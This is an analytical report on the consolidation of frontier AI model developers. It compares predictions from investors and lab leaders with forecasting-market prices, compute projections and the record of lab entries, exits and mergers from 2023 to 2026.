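An investor who puts $1 billion into each of five labs and sees four of them fail breaks even only if the survivor becomes five times as valuable. Many small startups have grown that much, but investors valued OpenAI at $840 billion in February 2026, according to Rolfes, and five times that is $4.2 trillion.

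Chow called this kind of diversification "simply indecisive," which seems too harsh. An investor who can't tell which labs are likelier to succeed gets the same average return from equal stakes in five labs as from one picked at random, with less risk of losing everything. Even someone who expects only one lab to survive might sensibly buy stakes in all five, so the portfolio is weak evidence of how many labs the investor expects to last. Diversification may also delay consolidation, because the money helps weaker labs keep training models.

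### Elad Gil's core players

Elad Gil, another investor in AI startups, thought in mid-2025 that the leaders for the next year or two had become clear. In *AI Market Clarity*, he named seven "core players" in language models: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. He called three or four of them "the clear winners" on benchmarks and in business adoption. He discussed Chinese developers separately, so his seven are not comparable with Lee's.

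Gil expected few new companies to join the core group, because competing took many billions of dollars. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) makes the same point about startups led by former OpenAI staff. Gil thought that Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines might find a new approach or keep raising money, but might also be acquired. He predicted many mergers "quite soon" across AI markets generally, since two leading startups could win a market by combining.

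He also explained why hyperscalers finance developers that might never repay them. Developers spend much of their money on cloud computing, so a hyperscaler can profit from the relationship even if its stake in the developer loses value. Rolfes estimates that Microsoft, Google and Amazon supplied about 40 per cent of the capital raised by the five private companies he covers. Microsoft owned roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and had promised $5 billion to Anthropic. Amazon had committed up to $8 billion to Anthropic and $50 billion to OpenAI, though most of the OpenAI commitment was conditional. These stakes are poor evidence that the hyperscalers expect both developers to survive.

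Gil had invested in Character.AI, which Cahn counted among the companies that had dropped out. He had also invested in Harvey, which sells AI products to lawyers, and Perplexity, which sells AI web search. Companies like these two benefit when several suppliers compete to sell them models.

### Dario Amodei's comparison with cloud computing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted "three, maybe four" developers in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He said cloud computing has about that many large companies because entry takes so much capital and expertise. A newcomer with $100 billion would still have to match the incumbents' skill, he said, and its entry would drive down the profits that made the market attractive. He did not say when he expected this to happen.

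Amodei expected the survivors to make money, and cited Cournot competition as the reason. Patel objected that there were already three leading firms and none made a profit. Amodei replied with a stylised example. A model costs $1 billion to train, and the next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion over its life. But the company also spends $10 billion that year training the model's successor, so it makes a loss.

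He thought the losses would end once training costs levelled off, which he believed they would have to do because computing power was tripling every year and no economy could grow that fast. In the Cournot formula, the number of survivors falls for as long as fixed costs grow faster than the market, so it depends on how soon training costs level off.

Patel also argued that discoveries in AI spread unusually quickly, which should make it hard for a few companies to keep the market to themselves. Amodei accepted that AI systems able to build other AI systems might let anyone enter. He thought this would make the whole economy easier to enter, and that it would come well after what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

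The comparison with cloud computing is imperfect. A cloud company can rent out a data centre for years, while a model may lose its customers to a better one within weeks. Some AI developers also give their models away, a practice with no close equivalent in cloud computing. Both differences make it harder for AI developers to recover the cost of entry. Amodei thinks models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which would make it easier.

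### Research firms and dissenters

The chip analyst Dylan Patel has forecast that only two developers will remain, arguing that computing power is scarce. Research firms tend to forecast spending, or the number of companies across the whole AI industry. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that sellers of AI agents would consolidate, with rich incumbents buying promising technology and staff. Pangeanic, a company that sells AI services, says Gartner has forecast that the number of generative AI companies will fall by 75 per cent by 2029. That count includes sellers of every kind, so it could fall that far even if no frontier developer left the market.

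Consultants at AlixPartners expect small AI startups to consolidate first, followed by the newer companies that rent out AI chips, according to Fierce Network's *Frenzied investment in AI is headed toward mass consolidation*. They think the largest platforms might not follow for several years. If the consultants are right, a wave of startup failures before 2030 would be weak evidence about consolidation among frontier developers.

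Analysts disagree on the size of the market. Gartner (2026) put worldwide spending on general-purpose generative models at $11.4 billion in 2025, while Rolfes put the market for foundation models, a similar category, at $50 billion. They probably count different things. But if the market were four times as large, the Cournot formula could give seven firms instead of three.

Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported in April that many people in the industry were betting on several winners. The lead had passed from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic since the previous autumn, and business customers were avoiding long contracts so they could switch providers. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, who would benefit if both succeeded, told Axios that a single dominant lab would be the greater worry. S&P Global (2026) also called the advantage of being first "fragile". These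 changes show that leading companies can overtake one another, but all three were already established.

Others expect models to become commodities, so alike that customers choose on price. Rolfes noted that prices had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023 and expected lasting profits to move to infrastructure and applications. Gartner forecast in March 2026 that the cost of running a trillion-parameter model would fall by over 90 per cent between 2025 and 2030. However, lower running costs do not reduce the cost of training, so they would not necessarily bring in more developers.

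Maximilian Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, treats the two questions separately. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, sorts possible markets by whether models become interchangeable and whether building one takes a great deal of capital:

| | Little capital needed | Much capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Interchangeable models** | "Generic AI": more companies catch up with the frontier | "Brent Crude AI": a few very large companies sell nearly identical models |
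| **Distinct models** | "Specialized Frontiers": different developers lead in different fields | "Big AI": only companies with hyperscale capital can keep up |

Commoditised models can therefore go with many developers or very few, so predicting falling prices is not the same as predicting how many companies will survive. Gartner forecasts that specialised models will grow from 12 to 17 per cent of spending on generative models between 2025 and 2026, which gives some support to the lower-left case. Gahntz gives no probabilities and advises governments to prepare for all four outcomes.

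### The predictions compared

| Forecaster | Date | Number | Horizon | Main reason | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's founders | 2023 | "an oligopoly" | none | computing costs and scarce researchers | raising money for Mistral |
| David Cahn | December 2024 | five | next round of training | capital | Sequoia's shares in OpenAI and xAI |
| Kai-Fu Lee | March 2025 | three in China, four in the US | "ultimately" | cheap competition from DeepSeek | founder of 01.AI |
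| Chow | spring 2025 | a few, if scaling continues | costs estimated for 2028 | cost of data centres | none disclosed |
| David Cahn, revised | mid-2025 | five and a new group of entrants | none | talent | as above, plus Safe Superintelligence |
| Elad Gil | mid-2025 | seven outside China, three or four of them ahead | one to two years | capital | shares in AI application companies |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | three, maybe four | none | cost of entry | chief executive of Anthropic |

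### How much weight the predictions deserve

The newsletter Confluence VC warns that investors who publish predictions are "incentivized to talk their book", meaning to promote what they own. For the head of a frontier developer, the most convenient prediction is that a few developers will remain. Gahntz finds that only "Big AI", in which a few companies earn oligopoly profits, would justify the developers' valuations. Predicting ten equal rivals would alarm Anthropic's investors, who had just valued it at $380 billion, and predicting a monopoly could draw scrutiny from competition authorities. Amodei told Patel, "All my lawyers never want me to say the word 'monopoly.'" He therefore had reason to say "three, maybe four" whatever he believed. Still, he knows far more than most outsiders about what it costs to compete, and his argument about entry costs holds up even if his authority is set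 aside.

Cahn, Lee and Gil all name OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Their agreement isn't three independent pieces of evidence, because they wrote within months of one another and those four companies were already among the leaders, though listing the current leaders is a sensible way to start a forecast. The total depends on marginal cases such as Meta, which Lee leaves out, and Mistral, which only Gil includes.

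Vague wording also makes the forecasts hard to test. In October 2026, Amodei's number was either too high or about right, depending on how far behind the leader a developer could be and still count. The venture firm Foundation Capital had made a more specific prediction, that Meta's Llama would become the standard open-weight model, as Linux did among open-source operating systems. The firm marked that prediction wrong in *Where AI is headed in 2026* because developers had split among several open-weight models.

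None of the predictions in the table came with a probability, so it will be hard to judge how wrong any failed prediction was. For example, six developers remaining in 2030 would mean Amodei was badly wrong if he had been 95 per cent sure of three or four, but only a little unlucky if he had been 50 per cent sure.

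## Forecasting platforms, projections and scenarios

Forecasting platforms can supply the probabilities and closing dates that the executives and investors left out. On Metaculus, users assign a probability to each possible answer, and the site scores them for accuracy. On Manifold, they bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability. Users of the two sites have asked how many frontier developers there will be, how many newcomers will join them and whether any two will merge. Between 12 and 67 people had answered each question at the last count, so a few new forecasts can change the result substantially.

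### The number of frontier labs at the end of 2025

In May 2023 three Metaculus users, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023), asked *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* A related question from the same month, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, judges frontier status by training compute, and four labs qualified that April. The median forecast for the end of 2025 rose towards six:

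| Date | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 5.2 | 3.8 to 7.0 | 27 |
| September 2025 | 5.6 | 4.2 to 7.7 | 52 |
| November 2025 | 6.0 | 4.6 to 8.1 | 67 |

The rise was not steady, since the median had already reached 6.1 when only 32 people had answered, according to Metaculus. The forecast for the same question on Manifold rose more sharply, from 5.3 in late October 2025 to 6.5 in December.

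The range of forecasts was slightly wider in November 2025, eight weeks before the deadline, than it had been eleven months earlier. Ranges normally narrow as a deadline approaches, because less can still happen. Few labs could have entered or left the frontier in eight weeks, so most of the remaining doubt was probably about which labs already met the definition.

Two other Metaculus questions tracked new arrivals. PeterWildeford (2023) asked *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?*, and the answer was yes by September 2023. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?*, and the answer was yes by May 2024. If China's first frontier lab appeared only in 2024, a lab in another country must have settled the earlier question, so at least two labs had joined the original four. There were then at least six by May 2024 if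 none of the four had dropped out, yet the median forecast in December 2024 was 5.2. Either forecasters expected a lab to fall behind during 2025, or some had not updated their answers for a long time.

The question was due to resolve on 31 December 2025, but there seems to be no public record of the result. Resolving it would have required compute figures that many labs do not publish.

### New developers before 2030

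Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) counts only labs that become leading labs within two years of their founding. In early 2025, the most popular answer was "0 or 1", but by November "2 or 3" had overtaken it. By June 2026, "0 or 1" was again ahead of "2 or 3", according to the related forecasts listed beside Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier*.

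| New leading labs | Early 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 43.8% | 40.8% | 49.8% |
| 2 or 3 | 37.9% | 44.9% | 32.9% |
| 4 or 5 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| 6 or more | 6.8% | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| Forecasters | 14 | 33 | 41 |

Opinion moved less than the changes in the leading bracket suggest. The average forecast, calculated from the midpoint of each bracket, was about two new labs on all three dates. In June 2026, forecasters still gave an even chance of two or more.

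The definition of a "leading" lab may also be broad. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection written partly for forecasting tournaments, calls a lab leading if, in the past two years, it has carried out a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest one at the time. If Metaculus uses the same definition, a newcomer needs only a hundredth of the compute used in the largest run. In September 2025, that hundredth was 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

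FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the timelines behind the AI 2027 scenario, applies a much stricter standard. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, which it published in August 2026, estimates when each of six well-funded new labs will have a frontier model, defined as one in the top five on a recognised index. If a lab releases nothing, its model counts only if credible reporting and independent expert assessment establish that it meets that standard.

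| Lab | Led by | Founded | Median date | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | June 2024 | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | March 2024 | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati | February 2025 | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | late 2025 | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
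| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean | August 2026 | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | late 2025 | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

On these figures, each of the six has less than a 10 per cent chance of reaching the top five within two years of its founding. Their first models are consistent with these low odds. Thinking Machines' Inkling ranked thirteenth of about a hundred models on Artificial Analysis' index, and Reflection's Beam 1.0, released in October 2026, scored 30 when fifth place required 54. FutureSearch expects the best-equipped of the six to have about 0.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028, while OpenAI is building towards ten gigawatts.

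A newcomer could still arrive before 2030, even though all six medians fall after that year. Each of the first five labs has at least a 10 per cent chance of success by the end of 2029. If those chances were independent, there would be at least a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that one or more succeeds. FutureSearch's reasoning suggests that they are far from independent. It expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the new labs has a serious model, which would shut out all of them at once.

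In early 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta on models, data, computing power, talent and research automation. Google had the best average rank, but the author gave more weight to talent and automation and picked Anthropic to lead at the end of the year. That forecast was correct as of mid-November, when Anthropic was first on the Intelligence Index. Because the article considered only these five companies, it could not have picked a newcomer or a Chinese developer.

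Manifold traders were much more optimistic about newcomers. The price in the market *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?*, which had 48 traders, rose from 60 per cent in January 2025 to 90 per cent in April. The market's rules may explain part of the optimism. Traders argued over whether a company could qualify by fine-tuning someone else's open-weight model, which would cost far less than training a new one.

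### Betting on a merger

Manifold's *Will any two top AI labs merge by EOY 2027?* covers the same five companies as FutureSearch's ranking. It resolves to yes if one of them acquires another and puts both under unified ownership and control. Partnerships, minority stakes and hiring deals do not normally count, though a de facto merger would. The market's creator decides unclear cases.

The price fell from 47 per cent in late October to 9 per cent in December 2025, by which time 12 people had traded a total of 489 units of play money. One automated trader endorsed an intermediate price of 22.7 per cent because it took the deadline to be almost four years away, when it was well under three. With so little money at stake, a single trader can move the price a long way, and nobody has much reason to correct it. A narrower Manifold market gave a 1 per cent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would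 merge by the end of 2025, which they did not.

Even a reliable price would cover only a small part of consolidation. The market would not pay out if Microsoft bought OpenAI, because Microsoft is not on the list. SpaceX is not on it either, so its merger with xAI does not count. The market also would not count a developer falling behind.

### Hundreds of models from a few developers

Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 seems to be evidence against consolidation. Epoch AI first projects the compute of each year's largest training run from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will use various fractions of that compute, distributed as in data for 2010 to 2024 but adjusted for how many models it expects near the top. Finally, it projects how many notable models developers will publish each year,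 draws that many from the distribution and counts those above the threshold.

Three inputs differ between scenarios. The conservative scenario assumes disappointing progress, and the aggressive one assumes investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute |
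|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 | 56 |

The figures in the last two columns differ so much because the threshold stays fixed while the largest training runs keep growing. If the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year from its September 2025 level, it will reach about 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by September 2029. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would then have used less than a two-thousandth as much compute as the largest run. The count above 10²⁶ is also cumulative, so it includes models whose developers may since have closed or stopped developing frontier models.

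In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, 61 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP even though only one or two developers still invest at the level of the frontier, so a large number of models is compatible with almost complete consolidation. Epoch AI also found in a sensitivity analysis that the number of models near the frontier has little effect on how many exceed that threshold by 2030. The projection of 235 models therefore provides almost no evidence about the number of frontier developers.

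The last column is more informative, but it still counts models, not developers. In the conservative scenario, one or two developers produce three models a year between them, or 1.5 to 3 models each. At the same rate, the eleven models in the median scenario would come from roughly four to seven developers. Epoch AI leaves forecasting the number of developers to future work, and it describes the historical trend in models near the frontier as weak.

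*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reaches similar results with a different method. It estimates the total compute available for AI, sets aside a share for training and divides that share among models of different sizes according to trends from 2017 to 2023. It projects, with 90 per cent confidence, that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. For thresholds set relative to the largest training run, its median projections hardly change from year to year. It projects about seven models a year within half an order of magnitude of the largest run (at least roughly a third of its compute) and about fifteen within one order of magnitude. The second figure is somewhat higher than in Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030.

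A stable number of models near the frontier would not rule out consolidation either. Seven models a year could come from seven developers or from two. Epoch AI's rules reduce this problem slightly by counting models that share a training run, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, as one.

### Gahntz's four markets

Both projections extend past trends. Gahntz sorts four possible markets by interchangeability and capital needs, and these markets have different implications for the number of developers.

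In "Generic AI", costs fall sharply and more companies catch up, so models resemble medicines whose patents have expired. In the Cournot formula, F falls, but S probably falls too, because developers earn little on a product that many others sell. The number of developers would rise only if training costs fell faster than profits. Gahntz expects the value to move to companies that build applications or have direct access to customers, some of which might train models at a loss.

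In "Brent Crude AI", Gahntz compares the few remaining developers to oil giants such as Exxon. The comparison works only if developers compete fairly gently on price. Oil companies invest in wells long before they sell the oil, much as firms in Cournot's model commit to a quantity. If AI developers had spare computing power and kept undercutting one another, as in Bertrand's model, the market would support only one of them. "Brent Crude AI" could therefore end with fewer developers than "Big AI", even though customers would see less difference between the AI models.

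In "Big AI", each generation of models needs more computing power, proprietary data and capital than the last. Gahntz thinks this would make AI a business for Big Tech, though today's frontier labs could also do well. Three or four developers might remain, including Anthropic and OpenAI if they could raise as much money as a hyperscaler. If they could not, there might still be three or four developers, all of them part of larger companies. In June 2026 nine forecasters on Metaculus gave a 70 per cent chance that the top two labs' annual revenue rate would exceed $1 trillion in 2030. Revenue that high would fit "Big AI" better than "Generic AI", though it would not show whether a third or fourth lab could survive.

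In "Specialized Frontiers", the number of frontier developers is ambiguous because general-purpose models become largely interchangeable, while companies with proprietary data and close ties to a particular industry build lasting leads in their own fields. A general index might show many developers with similar scores, but a list of the leaders in medicine, engineering and law might name entirely different companies, some of which would never have trained a general-purpose model.

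According to Gahntz, chipmakers and owners of computing power do well in all four scenarios, and each scenario risks excessive concentration somewhere in the industry. Even if there are many developers, they could all depend on the same few suppliers.

### What a yearly exit rate implies

Forecasters can also estimate how many developers will remain at the frontier from the chance that each one leaves in a given year. Suppose there are five developers, each with a 10 per cent chance of leaving every year, and no new ones enter. The probability that a given developer remains after four years is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, so the average number remaining is 5 × 0.656, or about 3.3. With a yearly exit rate of 5 per cent the average would be 4.1, and with 20 per cent it would be 2.0.

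The average hides a wide range of outcomes, and the range depends on whether developers fail separately or together. A funding crash, for example, would threaten all of them in the same year. Suppose that one year in ten, on average, is a crash year, in which each developer has a 55 per cent chance of exit, and that the chance is 5 per cent in other years. Each developer's average chance of exit is still

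0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%

If crashes strike at random, regardless of what happened the year before, each developer also has the same 0.656 chance of surviving four years. In the most extreme case, all five developers leave together or none does. The table gives the chance of each outcome, rounded to the nearest per cent:

| Developers left after four years | Separate failures | Occasional crash years | All leave together |
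|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 24% | 66% |
| 4 | 32% | 29% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 19% | 0% |
| 2 | 18% | 14% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| 0 | under 1% | 5% | 34% |
| **Average** | **3.3** | **3.3** | **3.3** |

Linking the failures does not change the average number of survivors, which is the sum of the five survival probabilities, but it widens the spread. Crash years double the chance that all five survive, from 12 to 24 per cent, and triple the chance that at most one does, from 5 to 15 per cent. Amodei's "three, maybe four" would come true 65 per cent of the time with separate failures but only 48 per cent with crash years. A forecaster who treats failures as separate could therefore be right about the exit rate and still be far too confident about the number of survivors.

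Mergers would account for few of the exits in this example. Taken at face value, Manifold's 9 per cent over two years implies a chance of about 4.6 per cent a year that a merger removes one of the five companies, or less than 1 per cent a year for each developer. Falling behind, closure and other causes would have to account for the other nine percentage points.

New developers could cancel out the decline. If one arrived at the end of the second year and another at the end of the fourth, and both faced the same exit rate as the existing developers, the average number of developers after four years would be 5.1. The average forecast on Metaculus is close to two arrivals. However, a lab can qualify there with a hundredth of the leader's compute, and such a lab would not necessarily replace one that had trained the best model in the world.

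## What entries, exits and mergers from 2023 to 2026 show

The last example assumed yearly exit rates of 5, 10 and 20 per cent. Enough developers have entered and left since 2023 to check those rates roughly, although the record covers less than four years and AI companies could raise money easily for most of that time.

### From one leader to sixteen developers

In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and OpenAI had most of the market. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months.

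By November 2024, sixteen labs had models that outranked the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra took this count from the LMSYS leaderboard, where users compare two models' answers to the same request and the site turns their votes into chess-style ratings. If model A's rating is Δ points above model B's, the probability that a user prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

By then, the original GPT-4 was rated 1186 and OpenAI's newest model 1340. With a gap of 154 points, users would have preferred the newer model 71 per cent of the time. A lab could therefore be one of the sixteen even if users preferred the leader's model to its own in about seven comparisons out of ten.

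Counting the labs close to the leader would have given about eight. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic were within 54 points of one another, and Meta was 73 points behind the top. Korinek and Vipra also placed three Chinese developers, 01.AI, Zhipu (now Z AI) and Alibaba's Qwen team, just behind the leading four. The count would still have risen from one to about eight in fourteen months.

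### How developers left

Three startups stopped competing at the frontier through acqui-hires in 2024. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of Inflection AI in March. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and several colleagues in June. In August Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left to found Character.AI. All three startups stayed in business without the people who had built their models. None had ever had the best model in the world, so the deals reduced the number of second-tier developers but not the number of leaders.

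Staff who join a developer through an acqui-hire can later leave it. Shazeer helped lead Google's Gemini models but had left the company again by July 2026, according to Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*. Those who leave can strengthen a third developer or start a new one.

01.AI withdrew deliberately, and from much closer to the frontier. Kai-Fu Lee announced the decision two months after Korinek and Vipra had ranked the company just behind the leaders. Two of the five other Chinese startups that TechNode grouped with it, Moonshot and Zhipu, had models among the world's best in July 2026. Lee may have been right that 01.AI could not afford to continue, but some startups in its position could.

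S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) has the widest sample of exits. It revisits 14 startups that led the field in early 2024, most of them model developers. Two years later, three of the ten best funded had gone bankrupt, lost their key staff in an acqui-hire or become "hollowed out". S&P Global also classes nine of the 14 as stalled, but it bases this on valuation growth and cautions that a stalled company is not necessarily failing. Most of the companies outside the top two had raised no money since early 2024, or had changed strategy when they could not keep up with the leading developers.

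Three exits among ten companies in two years is a rate of about 16 per cent a year, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. That is within the range assumed earlier, but with only ten companies, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from about 3 to 41 per cent. The rate is for startups, and is probably lower for developers that belong to larger companies.

### xAI's merger with SpaceX

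SpaceX's merger with xAI in early 2026 left the number of frontier developers unchanged. The effective number of developers also stayed the same, because SpaceX had no share of the AI model market before the merger. The merger did reduce the number of developers without a larger owner by one.

The merged company became a stronger competitor. In April 2026, soon after the merger, xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 9 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch AI's index. By August, Grok 4.6 was roughly level with OpenAI's best model and just behind Anthropic's on the Intelligence Index, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

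It is hard to tell how much of this recovery came from the merger. SpaceX had also bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and used Cursor's data to train Grok 4.5. xAI had raised $20 billion in a single funding round on its own, so it might well have survived without SpaceX.

While Grok was uncompetitive, SpaceX rented spare computing power to two rivals, according to *The Warring States Period*, a July 2026 essay for investors. Anthropic paid $1.25 billion a month and Google paid $920 million, or about $26 billion a year in total. The essay treats the rent as money for more training runs, which would help SpaceX catch up. But SpaceX would also lose income if these rivals failed, and it can only use the rented chips for its own research by giving up the rent.

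### Entries and returns

DeepSeek is the best-known entrant, but Moonshot has since overtaken it. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's best model was 4.4 points below OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro in November 2025 and 6.5 points below GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026, so the gap grew even as Moonshot's models improved. In July 2026, Kimi K3 entered the separate Intelligence Index in third place, 3 points behind the leader. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as the same three-trillion-parameter model with further training.

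Moonshot did this with surprisingly little training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Grok 4, released six months earlier, took about 86 times as much and scored slightly lower. A rule requiring at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would have excluded Moonshot half a year before it had the third-best model in the world. Kimi K2.5's estimated compute was also below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, as was that of DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

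Meta and SpaceX are better described as returning to the frontier than as entering it. Meta's Llama models had fallen behind closed models, and the company spent heavily on hiring researchers before returning with its Muse Spark models. By early September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored higher than every Google model on the Intelligence Index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

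The two most recent arrivals, Amazon's Ergo and Mistral's Large 4, are doubtful cases. Ergo trailed the leaders even on Amazon's own coding tasks. Mistral Large 4, like Kimi K3, passed none of its attempts at Surge AI's tax work. But the best model passed only 10.8 per cent, so a score of zero isn't enough to tell whether Mistral has left the frontier.

xAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral all date from 2023. No company founded after that was among the six developers with a model above 50 on the index in July 2026. There have been plenty of well-funded attempts, so either the barriers to entry have risen since 2023 or newer companies need more time.

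### The end of the "two-horse race"

Observers revised their count of leading developers several times in a year. Kan and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the clear "big 3" at the end of 2025. By spring 2026 Google had fallen behind, leaving Anthropic and OpenAI. By Artificial Analysis' count, four more developers had joined them by mid-July.

*The Warring States Period*, published that month, counts ten credible developers: five in the United States, four in China, and Mistral in France. Its author had recently seen a "two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI, and a year earlier had expected the cost of training to concentrate returns around those two and a few established companies. The essay concedes that this forecast underestimated how much money investors would give to challengers. DeepSeek had just raised over $7 billion, Zhipu $4 billion and Moonshot $2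 billion.

The essay does not conclude that entry has become easy. Google, Meta and SpaceX could fund repeated attempts with money from their other businesses, which few newcomers can do. The essay also argues that if one developer achieved recursive self-improvement, money and talent would concentrate there and the number of competitors could fall again.

Kan and colleagues soon made the opposite mistake about Google. On 7 August 2026, two days after Google replaced DeepMind's leadership, they wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of regaining the lead "have dropped to zero." One of them, Dylan Patel, has forecast that only two developers will remain. They had substantial evidence. Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers were leaving to start a company, many reinforcement learning specialists had already gone, and Google was selling Anthropic more than a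 fifth of the AI chips it would ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. They dismissed the possibility that new leaders would do better because they thought the real problem was a slow and timid company culture.

For a few weeks events seemed to support the forecast. In early September Google's best model ranked tenth. At the end of the month Gemini 4 Argon put Google back among the top three developers, and on 28 October Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, 82 days after the forecast. Google lost the lead again by mid-November. Resignations and chip sales may still hurt its later models, since Gemini 4 was probably well under way when the researchers left. But the forecast was wrong, because its probability of zero ruled out even a brief lead.

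### The gaps between developers

The table shows how far the leading developer is ahead of the second developer, the fifth developer and the best open-weight model, in index points, using each developer's best model. The last two gaps are more useful for judging consolidation than the first, which headlines usually report, because the top two developers can be close in a market of two or of twenty.

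| Index and date | Leader to second | Leader to fifth | Leader to best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, mid-June 2026 | 0.3 (Anthropic) | 8.1 (Alibaba) | 8.6 (Z AI) |
| Intelligence Index, 17 July 2026 | 1 (OpenAI) | 9 (Z AI and Meta) | 3 (Moonshot) |
| Intelligence Index version 5, 27 October 2026 | 1 (OpenAI) | at most 26 | 12 (Moonshot) |

The rows use different scales, so comparing values down a column can mislead. Epoch AI's estimates also have wide margins of error. Its June interval is 158 to 170 for the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and 151 to 160 for Alibaba in fifth place, so even the gap between them is uncertain.

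Much of the apparent change between July and October comes from the move to version 5, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kimi had scored 55 on the old version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and was 2 points ahead.

The leaders have since moved further ahead. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, 5 points above its predecessor and behind only Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed a day later with 61. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, but that gap matches the October scores. If Kimi's score is still 46, it now trails the top model by at least 16 points.

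How far open-weight models lag also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's average for 2026 is four months across all subjects, but its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't practise on, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost half. Private tests may overstate it, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores.

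In late 2026, three developers were close together at the top, with a wider gap behind them than in July. Rankings on individual tests were less orderly. On the day Gemini 4 Carbon took first place overall, models from Moonshot, Meta and SpaceXAI all beat it on Artificial Analysis' test of long office projects.

### How the predictions have fared

Most of the earlier predictions had no date or rule for counting developers, so the verdicts below are provisional. Here, a developer counts as near the frontier if it came within ten points of the leader on the Intelligence Index at any time in 2026.

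| Prediction | Record to December 2026 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Vipra and Korinek, 2023: a tendency towards natural monopoly | GPT-4 lost its lead after about a year | Wrong |
| Mistral's founders, 2023: an oligopoly | Three companies lead, and Mistral is not one of them | Right about the market |
| Cahn, December 2024: five finalists, some of which would fall behind in 2025 | All five were near the frontier in 2026, as were Moonshot and Z AI | Right names, but incomplete |
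| Lee, March 2025: four survivors in the United States, three in China | The four American companies were near the frontier, but so was Meta; Moonshot and Z AI did better than Lee expected | Good on the United States, poor on China |
| Gil, mid-2025: seven core players outside China | Five were near the frontier; Microsoft and Mistral were not | Five out of seven |
| Amodei, February 2026: three, maybe four | Three lead closely, but six were near the frontier in July | Impossible to score without a counting rule |
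| Kan and colleagues, August 2026: no chance that Google would lead again | Google led in October | Wrong |

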